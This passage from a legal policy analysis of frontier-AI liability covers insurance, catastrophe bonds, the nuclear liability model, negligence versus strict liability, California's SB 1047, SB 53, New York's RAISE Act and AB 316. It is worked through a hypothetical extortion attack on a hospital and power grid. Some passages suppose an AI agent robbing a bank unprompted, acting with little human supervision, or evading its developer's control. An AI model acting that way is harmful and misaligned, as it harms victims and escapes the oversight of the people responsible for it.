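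Supporters also expect insurers to make their customers safer. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that insurers spread good practice, pay for safety research and conduct audits, because their profits depend on judging risk accurately. It cites Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools as an early example of insurance-like cover for AI. Such claims are frequent and modest compared with a blackout that kills people, so the example is weak evidence about catastrophic harm. Trout helped write the article and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the argument. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that other scholars think insurers' ability and willingness to supervise their customers are often overstated.

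In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) accept that conventional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI and propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors in these bonds earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which pays for the damage. Capital markets hold far more money than insurers do, and because investors could lose their money, they would demand higher interest from a careless laboratory than from a careful one. However, investors price hurricane bonds using long records of past storms, and they have no such record for AI disasters.

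### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator must buy private insurance for its reactors up to a set amount. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators must contribute to a shared pool. Once the pool is empty, the operators owe nothing more, and victims or the public bear the rest of the loss.

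Kierans and colleagues see two lessons in this system. Compensation would reach victims quickly, and the cap on liability gives companies a reason to accept demanding safety standards. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers that document their risk management thoroughly, and that certified developers would have their liability capped. They also point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate.

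A cap helps victims of moderate accidents, but it weakens deterrence for the largest ones. If the law capped the $50 billion developer's liability at $10 billion, its expected payment for the $1 trillion disaster would fall from $500 million to $100 million. The $2 billion precaution would then save it only $50 million in expected liability. Weil rejects the nuclear model for this reason. He thinks it makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate people. In his view it was tolerable for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe and regulators could require them to, whereas nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

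Because every member of a pool would pay for every other member's accident, each would want its rivals to be careful, an advantage Weil does not discuss. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a pool with so few members could not grow very large. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the cap limits compensation without reducing the risk.

### Making fault provable

Even a solvent developer is unlikely to be held liable for negligence if nobody can show what it did wrong. Kierans and colleagues propose using records to address this. They argue that voluntary standards already have legal force, because US courts judge a company by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court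 could similarly hold that a developer should have followed the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even if its competitors ignored it.

Kierans and colleagues want the framework to require more than completed checklists. Researchers who studied Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that companies complied on paper while overlooking inconvenient facts. Kierans and colleagues would therefore have developers record how they traded off risk against other goals, and why. They also draw on aviation, where a standard called DO-178C requires software makers to document each stage of development so that the authorities can audit it.

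They claim that this would benefit developers too, citing a multi-year study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. That may be true for a company whose records show diligence, but the companies that most need a voluntary scheme are unlikely to join it, because they would fear creating evidence for claimants.

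Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, and could treat doing so as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan prefers to penalise developers that fail to look for or disclose risks, and suggests that they should pay more than the victims lost when those risks cause harm. He also suggests that, after a catastrophe, a developer's directors and officers could be personally liable if it had not employed independent evaluators or had not used a safeguard that a comparable developer did use. Personal liability would apply to people who still have something to lose when the company is bankrupt. Ramakrishnan offers these as possibilities, and doubts that any of them would fully offset the incentive to avoid looking for danger.

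He also proposes a change that judges could make on their own. Courts would treat it as a malfunction when a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or that plainly violates people's expectations of safety. Victims could then take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Part of the reason is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access.

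This doctrine would help the user whose AI agent robs a bank unprompted. It might not help the families in the test scenario, because the model did what the extortionists wanted. The families would have to argue that people expect a model with safeguards against such attacks to refuse to help.

### Innovation, open models and the courts

Weil has two answers to the objection that strict liability would make developers hold back useful abilities that mostly benefit others. If a release is worthwhile, customers should be willing to pay a price that covers its risks. If the benefits go to people who are not customers, the government should subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers for free.

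Ramakrishnan thinks the second answer overlooks how developers would behave from day to day. If a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could help an attacker, a strictly liable developer would want the model to refuse, however large the developer's general subsidy. Only a subsidy for that type of answer in that type of situation would change this, and no legislature is likely to write one. Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on everyday, dual-use requests. His argument counts for less against Weil's core case, a model that could help somebody attack a power network from start to finish, because society usually wants the model to refuse such requests.

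*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Whether they would depends on how the rules are designed. Strict liability alone does little to deter a start-up from risking enormous harm, because the start-up has few assets to lose. Compulsory insurance is a heavier burden, since the start-up would have to buy cover that a rich competitor could provide from its own capital.

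The same conflict is sharper for open models. A developer that publishes its weights gives away most of the benefits and cannot monitor users or withdraw the model afterwards, so strict liability might end such releases. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a mistake in some cases, because outside researchers need open models to study safety, and defenders may need them to find software flaws before attackers do. But he also shows that strict liability could encourage open releases, because victims will find it harder to trace an attack to an open model, and a developer might publish the weights to avoid lawsuits. Under negligence, a jury could hold that choice against the developer.

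Weil would hold a company such as Meta liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of its open model. He accepts that liability cannot address a more indirect harm, in which an open release helps competitors catch up and the leading laboratories respond by becoming careless, so he thinks some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

Judges and juries may also lack the expertise to decide such cases. Weil sees this as a reason for strict liability, because courts would not have to define reasonable care in a field with no agreed standard. They would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which may be the harder question after a cyberattack, and the punitive damages he proposes would raise another technical question. Ramakrishnan notes a separate advantage of negligence suits. To prove fault, the victims' lawyers have to find out how the company made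 its decisions, and the resulting publicity can deter other companies more than the damages do.

### Whether safety regulation would do better

Courts often take years to reach a final judgment, and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that governments forced to choose between regulation and tort law should probably choose regulation. They still see liability as a useful addition to regulation because it can deal with dangers that regulators did not anticipate, and because companies may find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than a single agency.

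Weil would instead put liability at the centre and use regulation to fill the gaps. Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, and he argues that regulators are good at enforcing known precautions but bad at getting companies to find new ones. He answers the complaint that courts are slow by asking legislatures to set the liability rules in advance, since companies respond to what they expect to pay.

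Ramakrishnan has moved away from Weil's position. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that governments should build on tort law, because knowledge of AI safety was immature and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were emerging. He now considers regulation before harm occurs urgently necessary, with independent experts empowered to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks.

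The calculation at the start of this section supports his view for harms too large for any company to pay for. Weil himself would consider requiring advance approval, as for new medicines, if near misses turned out to be rare. He also concedes that liability works poorly when a government takes over AI development, when a foreign company has no assets in the country where the harm occurs, and when a developer cannot protect its model from a foreign government's hackers.

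The two sides are closer on insurance than their titles suggest. Under Weil's rule, a developer that could neither buy insurance nor insure itself could not deploy its model, so insurers could block its release much as a licensing agency could. Unlike an agency, an insurer would risk its own money on the decision, but only up to the policy limit. It would have no more financial reason than the developer to care about harm beyond that limit.

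## California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 combined the two approaches that divide scholars, regulation before harm occurs and liability afterwards. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did not. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

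Because legislators amended the bill ten times (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*), many criticisms from that summer concern provisions that were later removed. The final version, called the enrolled text, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

### Which models and which harms

The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would change only with inflation.

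A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer.

The bill's harm threshold was its definition of "critical harm", which had four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
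- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

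The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but not if the only other sources were competitors' covered models.

### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and to be able to shut it down completely. A complete shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

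The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer could choose the tests and safeguards, but had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, they could not have released the model. For covered models, that rule would have settled the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over whether a release can itself be negligent.

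From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. A senior officer would also have had to sign an annual statement estimating, among other things, the risk that the protocol would be insufficient. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) told developers that he had rejected automatic liability for damage, a licensing requirement and a right for any member of the public to sue.

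The central question in such a suit would usually be whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the model's risks. None was conclusive, so a good protocol would help a developer's defense but would not guarantee that it avoided liability.

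The bill would have allowed the attorney general to seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, on or after 1 January 2026. It capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one, regardless of the amount of harm. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits were $10 million and $30 million.

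The bill would also have let the attorney general seek uncapped monetary damages, as well as punitive damages under California's general rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. A court could have ordered the developer to change its conduct even before anyone was harmed.

SB 1047 would have barred developers from using contracts to waive liability under the bill or shift it to their customers. It would also have let courts make a whole group of companies pay if the group had purposely and unreasonably structured itself to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

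SB 1047 preserved all existing rights and remedies, so injured people could still sue for negligence or product liability under ordinary tort law.

### The bill applied to the test scenario

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and the extortionists struck a Californian hospital and power network in 2026 with a covered model.

The attack fits the second branch of "critical harm" if the model conducted it or supplied precise instructions. The $700 million loss exceeds the threshold, though the developer might argue that "damage" excludes lost business. The definition could then depend on whether 60 deaths count as mass casualties, and a court would probably find that they do. The attorney general could seek a penalty without proving critical harm, because a violation that caused a single death was enough under the bill. The threshold mattered mainly because it defined the risk the developer had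 to guard against.

To prove breach, the attorney general would argue that the safeguards were careless or that the developer should not have released the model. The families would make the same argument in a negligence suit, but the state would have much better evidence. It could demand the full protocol and the full audit report, and it would already hold the officer's signed estimate of how likely the protocol was to fail. In its defense, the developer would compare its safeguards with those of its rivals. The state would still bear the burden of proof because the bill contained no presumption of breach or causality.

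For a model whose training used $500 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $50 million, and it would go into a state law-enforcement fund. Damages could be far higher. Wiener said the attorney general would seek them "on behalf of the public", but the bill did not specify whose losses they covered or how the families would receive any of the money.

The families, the hospital and the power company would therefore still need their own lawsuits. They could, however, read the published protocol and audit report and cite any violation as evidence of negligence. But SB 1047 did not require developers to carry insurance, so it left the judgment-proof problem largely unsolved.

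### Models that other people modify

If the developer had instead published the model's weights and the extortionists had fine-tuned the safeguards away, ordinary tort law would leave a jury to decide whether the tampering broke the chain of causation. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from "covered model derivatives" as well as from the model itself. The developer's tests would have had to account for later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. Under the bill, the tampering would therefore have been no defence if the developer should have expected it.

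Under SB 1047, responsibility passed from the original developer to whoever fine-tuned a model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill did not require the original developer to be able to shut down copies it no longer controlled, so developers could still publish model weights.

The bill's definition of a derivative was flawed. Read literally, it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A cheap alteration, such as the one to Llama 2 that Bengio described to senators, would not have counted. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, so the sponsors evidently meant to include such models. The attorney general could also have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm. Still, a defence lawyer would have argued for the literal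 reading.

Causation also limited liability. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could have made a dangerous model just as easily without the developer's model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. That test could have brought back the problem of the attacker who might have switched to a rival's model, although the phrase "materially enabled" might have let a court be less strict.

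Zoe Lofgren of California, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, predicted in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that companies would stop releasing models openly if they were held responsible for other people's misuse of them. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) likewise warned that legislation would gradually end open models near the frontier.

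This prediction is plausible for models that can help destroy a power network, because a meaningful duty of care for them would probably discourage some releases. It is less convincing for other models, because a developer whose tests found no such capability would have had little to fear. Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo made a better point in a later letter, which was that a developer elsewhere could publish a model and Californians could download it. Wiener maintained that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, but the enrolled bill's definition of a developer did not require any link to the state.

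### What the amendments of August 2024 changed

The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the most important changes to the bill on 15 August, after months of lobbying. Calvin's overview describes most of them. Two weeks before the approval, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had quoted several of the earlier provisions in a protest letter.

| Subject | Before August | Enrolled text |
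|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm, or with an imminent threat to public safety |
| Statements to the state | Certified under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Court orders | Shutdown or deletion of a model named as remedies | Injunctions under general rules |
| Fine-tuning | Threshold in operations only | Must also cost more than $10 million |
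| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |

The change from "assurance" to "care" mattered most for liability. Assurance concerns the result, so a developer might have had to vouch that its model was safe, whereas care concerns the company's conduct, as in negligence. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. On this point the enrolled text was milder than the scientists' proposal in *Science*, which would have held developers liable for safety claims that later proved false.

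Earlier drafts also let a developer exempt a model before training it. To do so, according to LegiPlex, the developer had to determine that the model would have no hazardous capability. In June, the California Assembly Privacy Committee proposed removing this exemption.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for many of the August changes. In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators moved from "pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence. Under its proposal, companies would write their own safety protocols, and the state would punish only dishonesty, failure to publish or follow a protocol, and conduct that posed an imminent danger. A developer whose weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it, even if someone else carried out the attack.

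Legislators dropped the proposed regulator and made the protocol's quality a factor in judging care, as Anthropic wanted. They kept the open-ended fourth category of "critical harm", the 72-hour deadline and the rule that cloud providers must identify large customers. In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous.

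### Existing duty or new exposure?

Wiener's main answer to worried developers was that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its maker. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill listed the general duty of ordinary care in California's Civil Code as existing law. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than liability under tort law. Any victim can sue in tort over a model of any size and harm of any scale, while SB 1047 would have let one official sue a handful of companies.

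Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than Wiener claimed. A contract between developer and user governs most software, and California courts often do not let a party to a contract sue in negligence for a purely financial loss. That is correct, but it hardly affects the test scenario, because the families of dead patients have no contract with the developer and death is not a purely financial loss.

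The firm had a stronger argument about enforcement. Ordinary tort law does not require audits or protocols, and a developer normally pays nothing until it injures somebody. SB 1047 would have let the state sue with public funds, collect penalties, and seek court orders before any accident. In July, Wiener had also overstated how narrow his bill was, writing that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. Yet three weeks later, Anthropic objected in a letter that the state could seek large penalties when nobody had been harmed. The August amendments narrowed that power.

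Even the part of SB 1047 that restated existing law would have weakened developers' legal position. No court had decided how the general duty of care applied when someone else misused a frontier model, so developers could still argue that they had no duty. The bill would have made that argument very difficult for covered developers. Anthropic welcomed this. It argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from planning an attack on its machine, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. It believed that whoever trains a model has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so it stood to lose less than rivals that had none.

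Y Combinator took the opposite view. In a passage quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), it argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who abuse the tools, because developers cannot predict every application. The bill did not require developers to do so; it covered a few kinds of catastrophe, which they were already testing for. In the scenario, the developer had predicted the misuse before it released the model.

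### Scientists, companies and members of Congress

The scientists who had asked for liability in 2023 disagreed with other prominent researchers over this bill. In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig jointly wrote in support of the bill, which they considered the minimum needed for effective regulation. Hinton also called it a sensible approach and asked for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Wiener's office reprinted in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

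Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in a magazine essay that month that the bill would punish original developers for misuse they could not predict. She also feared it would hurt academic researchers who depend on open models. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, opposed the bill because of the legal risk to open releases.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) raised a different objection in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly after the August amendments. They wrote that AI safety remained an unsolved technical problem, with underdeveloped standards, benchmarks and tests. They cited testimony that the linguist Emily Bender gave before Wiener introduced the bill, and a paper disputing that large models acquire abilities suddenly. They concluded that California lacked the evidence for such a restrictive law, but they supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers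 and its public reporting rules.

Anthropic agreed that nobody yet knew the best safety practices but drew the opposite conclusion about liability. It reasoned that officials who cannot tell which precautions work should not prescribe them, and that holding companies responsible for results gives the people who know most a reason to find out what works. Anthropic's inference seems better for a duty of care, which can develop as knowledge improves. The objection that best practices are unknown has more force against compulsory audits, because an auditor needs something definite to check.

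Lofgren, Eshoo and six other Californian members of the House had already urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its earlier form. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed it. Opponents in Congress wanted federal rules, as did OpenAI. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that national security and competition with China required federal regulation, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The letter did not discuss liability. Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state officials enforcing safety protocols on weapons risks.

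### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed a weaker, amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to regulating models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply stringent standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large model.

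The point about small models is correct for the attorney general's powers. If the extortionists had used a specialised hacking model that cost $20 million to train, the state would have had no claim under SB 1047 against its developer. The Government Operations Agency had no power to close this gap by lowering the $100 million threshold. As computing became cheaper, equally capable models would also have dropped out of the bill's coverage. But the families could still have sued the smaller developer for negligence, a right SB 1047 expressly preserved.

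Newsom's preference for looking at how people deploy a system suits a hospital that uses AI to choose treatments, but not the test scenario. Extortionists would not comply with a required risk assessment, so the precautions that could stop them have to come from whoever trains or runs the model. The blogger thezvi made a similar criticism in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that rules about use are hard to enforce against users and harder to enforce against the systems themselves.

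Newsom's veto did not reject the idea that developers should be liable for catastrophes. His message does not object to the bill's liability provisions or mention the attorney general's suits, damages, reasonable care or responsibility for modified models. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, accepted that the state might have to act without Congress, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not explain whether "bad actors" meant careless developers or only criminals. He also asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, a demand that applies to any kind of regulation.

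Wiener responded that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In July he had stressed how broadly developers were already liable. The two statements are compatible only if ordinary tort law, which judges apply after the harm, does not count as a restriction. The veto left that law untouched, so the families in the scenario would have kept any claim they had but lost the published protocol, audit report and statutory duty that might have helped them prove it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) restored part of that disclosure, and its findings also concede Newsom's point about smaller developers.

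## Disclosure laws with fines in California and New York after the veto

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, kept the written safety plan from SB 1047 but dropped the attorney general's power to sue for damages. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and do what they published, or the state can fine them. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also relies on publication and fines. Under both laws, people injured by a model must still seek compensation through ordinary tort law.

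### The working group's influence

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and legislators drew on its advice when they wrote SB 53. The group had little influence on the statute's approach to liability. SB 53 contains neither the insurance that the group's draft report favoured nor the liability that Weil and Arnold thought insurance would need.

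The group had more effect on a proposal for outside audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to hire third-party auditors every year from 2030. *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, traced the idea to the group's recommendations. Legislators removed the audits before the bill passed. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, as the committee noted. Victims lost more from the removal of the audits than from the lower fine, because an audit report would have been independent evidence of whether a developer had followed its plan.

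### Which disasters SB 53 covers

According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. The first is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

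- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The state can fine a developer even if nobody has died. The harm threshold determines which dangers the published plan must address and which incidents the developer must report.

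The second item in the list is narrower than its counterpart in SB 1047, which would also have covered cyberattacks that people carried out using precise instructions from a model. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's open-ended category for other harms of comparable severity.

### Fines for broken promises

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training costs. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document or report an incident, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or break their own safety plan. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

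For the smallest company in this class, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. The act contains no rule for counting violations, so a court might have to decide whether a developer that skipped a promised test on five models broke the law once or five times. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

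SB 53's rule on false statements is much milder than the liability for falsified safety claims that the scientists proposed in *Science*. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose safeguards fail therefore owes no fine for having honestly and reasonably described them as adequate.

### A broken safety plan as evidence

SB 53 does not let victims collect damages when a developer breaks its published plan, but the breach could help them in a negligence suit. The act preserves existing rights and remedies, and courts often give great weight to violations of a statute designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

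The developer would argue that SB 53 is not that sort of statute, because the legislature declared its intent to "create more transparency". The victim could answer that the act requires developers to implement and comply with their plans as well as publish them, and that its findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The victim seems to have the better argument, since a duty to follow a plan would be pointless if the act were meant only to inform readers. Even a judge who disagreed could let the jury hear that the developer had ignored precautions it chose.

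The weakness is that each developer writes its own plan, so it has a reason to make few promises and keep them vague, which makes them harder to break. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring every large developer's plan to address certain subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the security of model weights. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a victim's lawyer could show the jury when a company lowered its standards and what reason it gave.

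Following the plan does not protect a developer either, because the act does not relieve anyone of duties under other law. Its findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". That passage creates no duty, but a claimant could quote it against a developer whose plan was too weak for the danger.

Victims could read the published plan and the report that accompanies each new model, which must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years, so a court could still demand it. Incident reports to the state and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain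 people inside the company, and lets them sue over retaliation, but it does not protect employees who go to a victim's lawyer.

### SB 53 applied to the test scenario

The 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50. The $700 million loss does not reach $1 billion, but either number is enough.

The harder question is who carried out the attack. If the extortionists directed each step and used the model for advice, the attack falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so the developer would have had no duty under SB 53 to plan for it or report it. If they only named the targets and left the model to break in by itself, the attack could qualify. The developer would argue that choosing a hospital, launching the attack and demanding a ransom amount to meaningful human oversight. The families would have had a simpler case under SB 1047, because precise instructions from the model would have been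 enough.

Even if a court finds that the law applies, the failure of the safeguards is not in itself a violation. The developer would owe no fine if it had installed the safeguards its plan described, reported its test results accurately and notified the state within 15 days. If it had skipped a promised test and then published a misleading statement about its compliance, the attorney general could seek $2 million for two violations. That is about 0.3% of the losses, and none of it would go to the families, the hospital or the power company.

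The families would bring their own suit for negligence, using the published documents as evidence. If the developer's plan treated attacks on infrastructure as a catastrophic risk, the documents should show that it knew its model could help with them. The families would still have to prove that better safeguards, or a decision not to release the model, would have prevented the deaths. SB 53 also has no provision for a developer that cannot pay damages.

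### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

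| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Based on computing power | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
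| Right for victims to sue under the act | None | Expressly barred | None in general |

The RAISE Act's original penalties equalled what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, and the amendment cut them by 90 percent. The figures for both versions of the RAISE Act come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

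The version that passed in 2025 also dealt directly with criminals who misuse a model. According to PYMNTS's summary, harm inflicted by another person would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. A jury in an ordinary negligence suit would consider much the same points. In the test scenario, the developer's own tests would establish foreseeability, and the main dispute would be whether stronger safeguards would have stopped the extortionists. The 2026 amendment brought the law closer to SB 53, which has no such conditions and mostly leaves out attacks that people direct.

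Neither version gives victims a direct remedy. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reads the original text as expressly prohibiting a private right of action. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which anticipated the lower penalties, found no general right for third parties to sue. A victim's family could still bring a negligence suit in New York and offer a violation as evidence. The developer would object that legislators who barred private suits did not want private claimants to benefit from the act. A judge might find that persuasive, although suing under a statute is different from using it to show what reasonable care requires.

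Two features could make the New York law more useful to claimants than California's. New York requires developers to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so there will be an earlier written record of what the company knew. The amended New York act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. If the department sets specific requirements, a jury could compare a developer's conduct with an official standard instead of the developer's own plan.

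### AB 316 and harm that an AI causes by itself

Another California law, AB 316, limits what defendants can argue in lawsuits brought by victims. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

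The law was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won with this argument. It cited an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger $812.02.

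The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence about foreseeability. Legislators responded by amending the bill in September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and blame other people or companies for part of the harm.

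If a user asks an AI agent to make money and it breaks into a bank, AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the agent, and not the company, committed the theft. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the theft, a defense the scientists had tried to rule out in *Science*. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, acknowledged that the bill did not make claimants' cases any easier to prove.

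In the test scenario, AB 316 would matter only if the model had run the attack largely by itself. In that case, the developer could not blame the model, but it could still blame the extortionists, or the hospital if its security was poor.

### SB 813, from a liability shield to a piece of evidence

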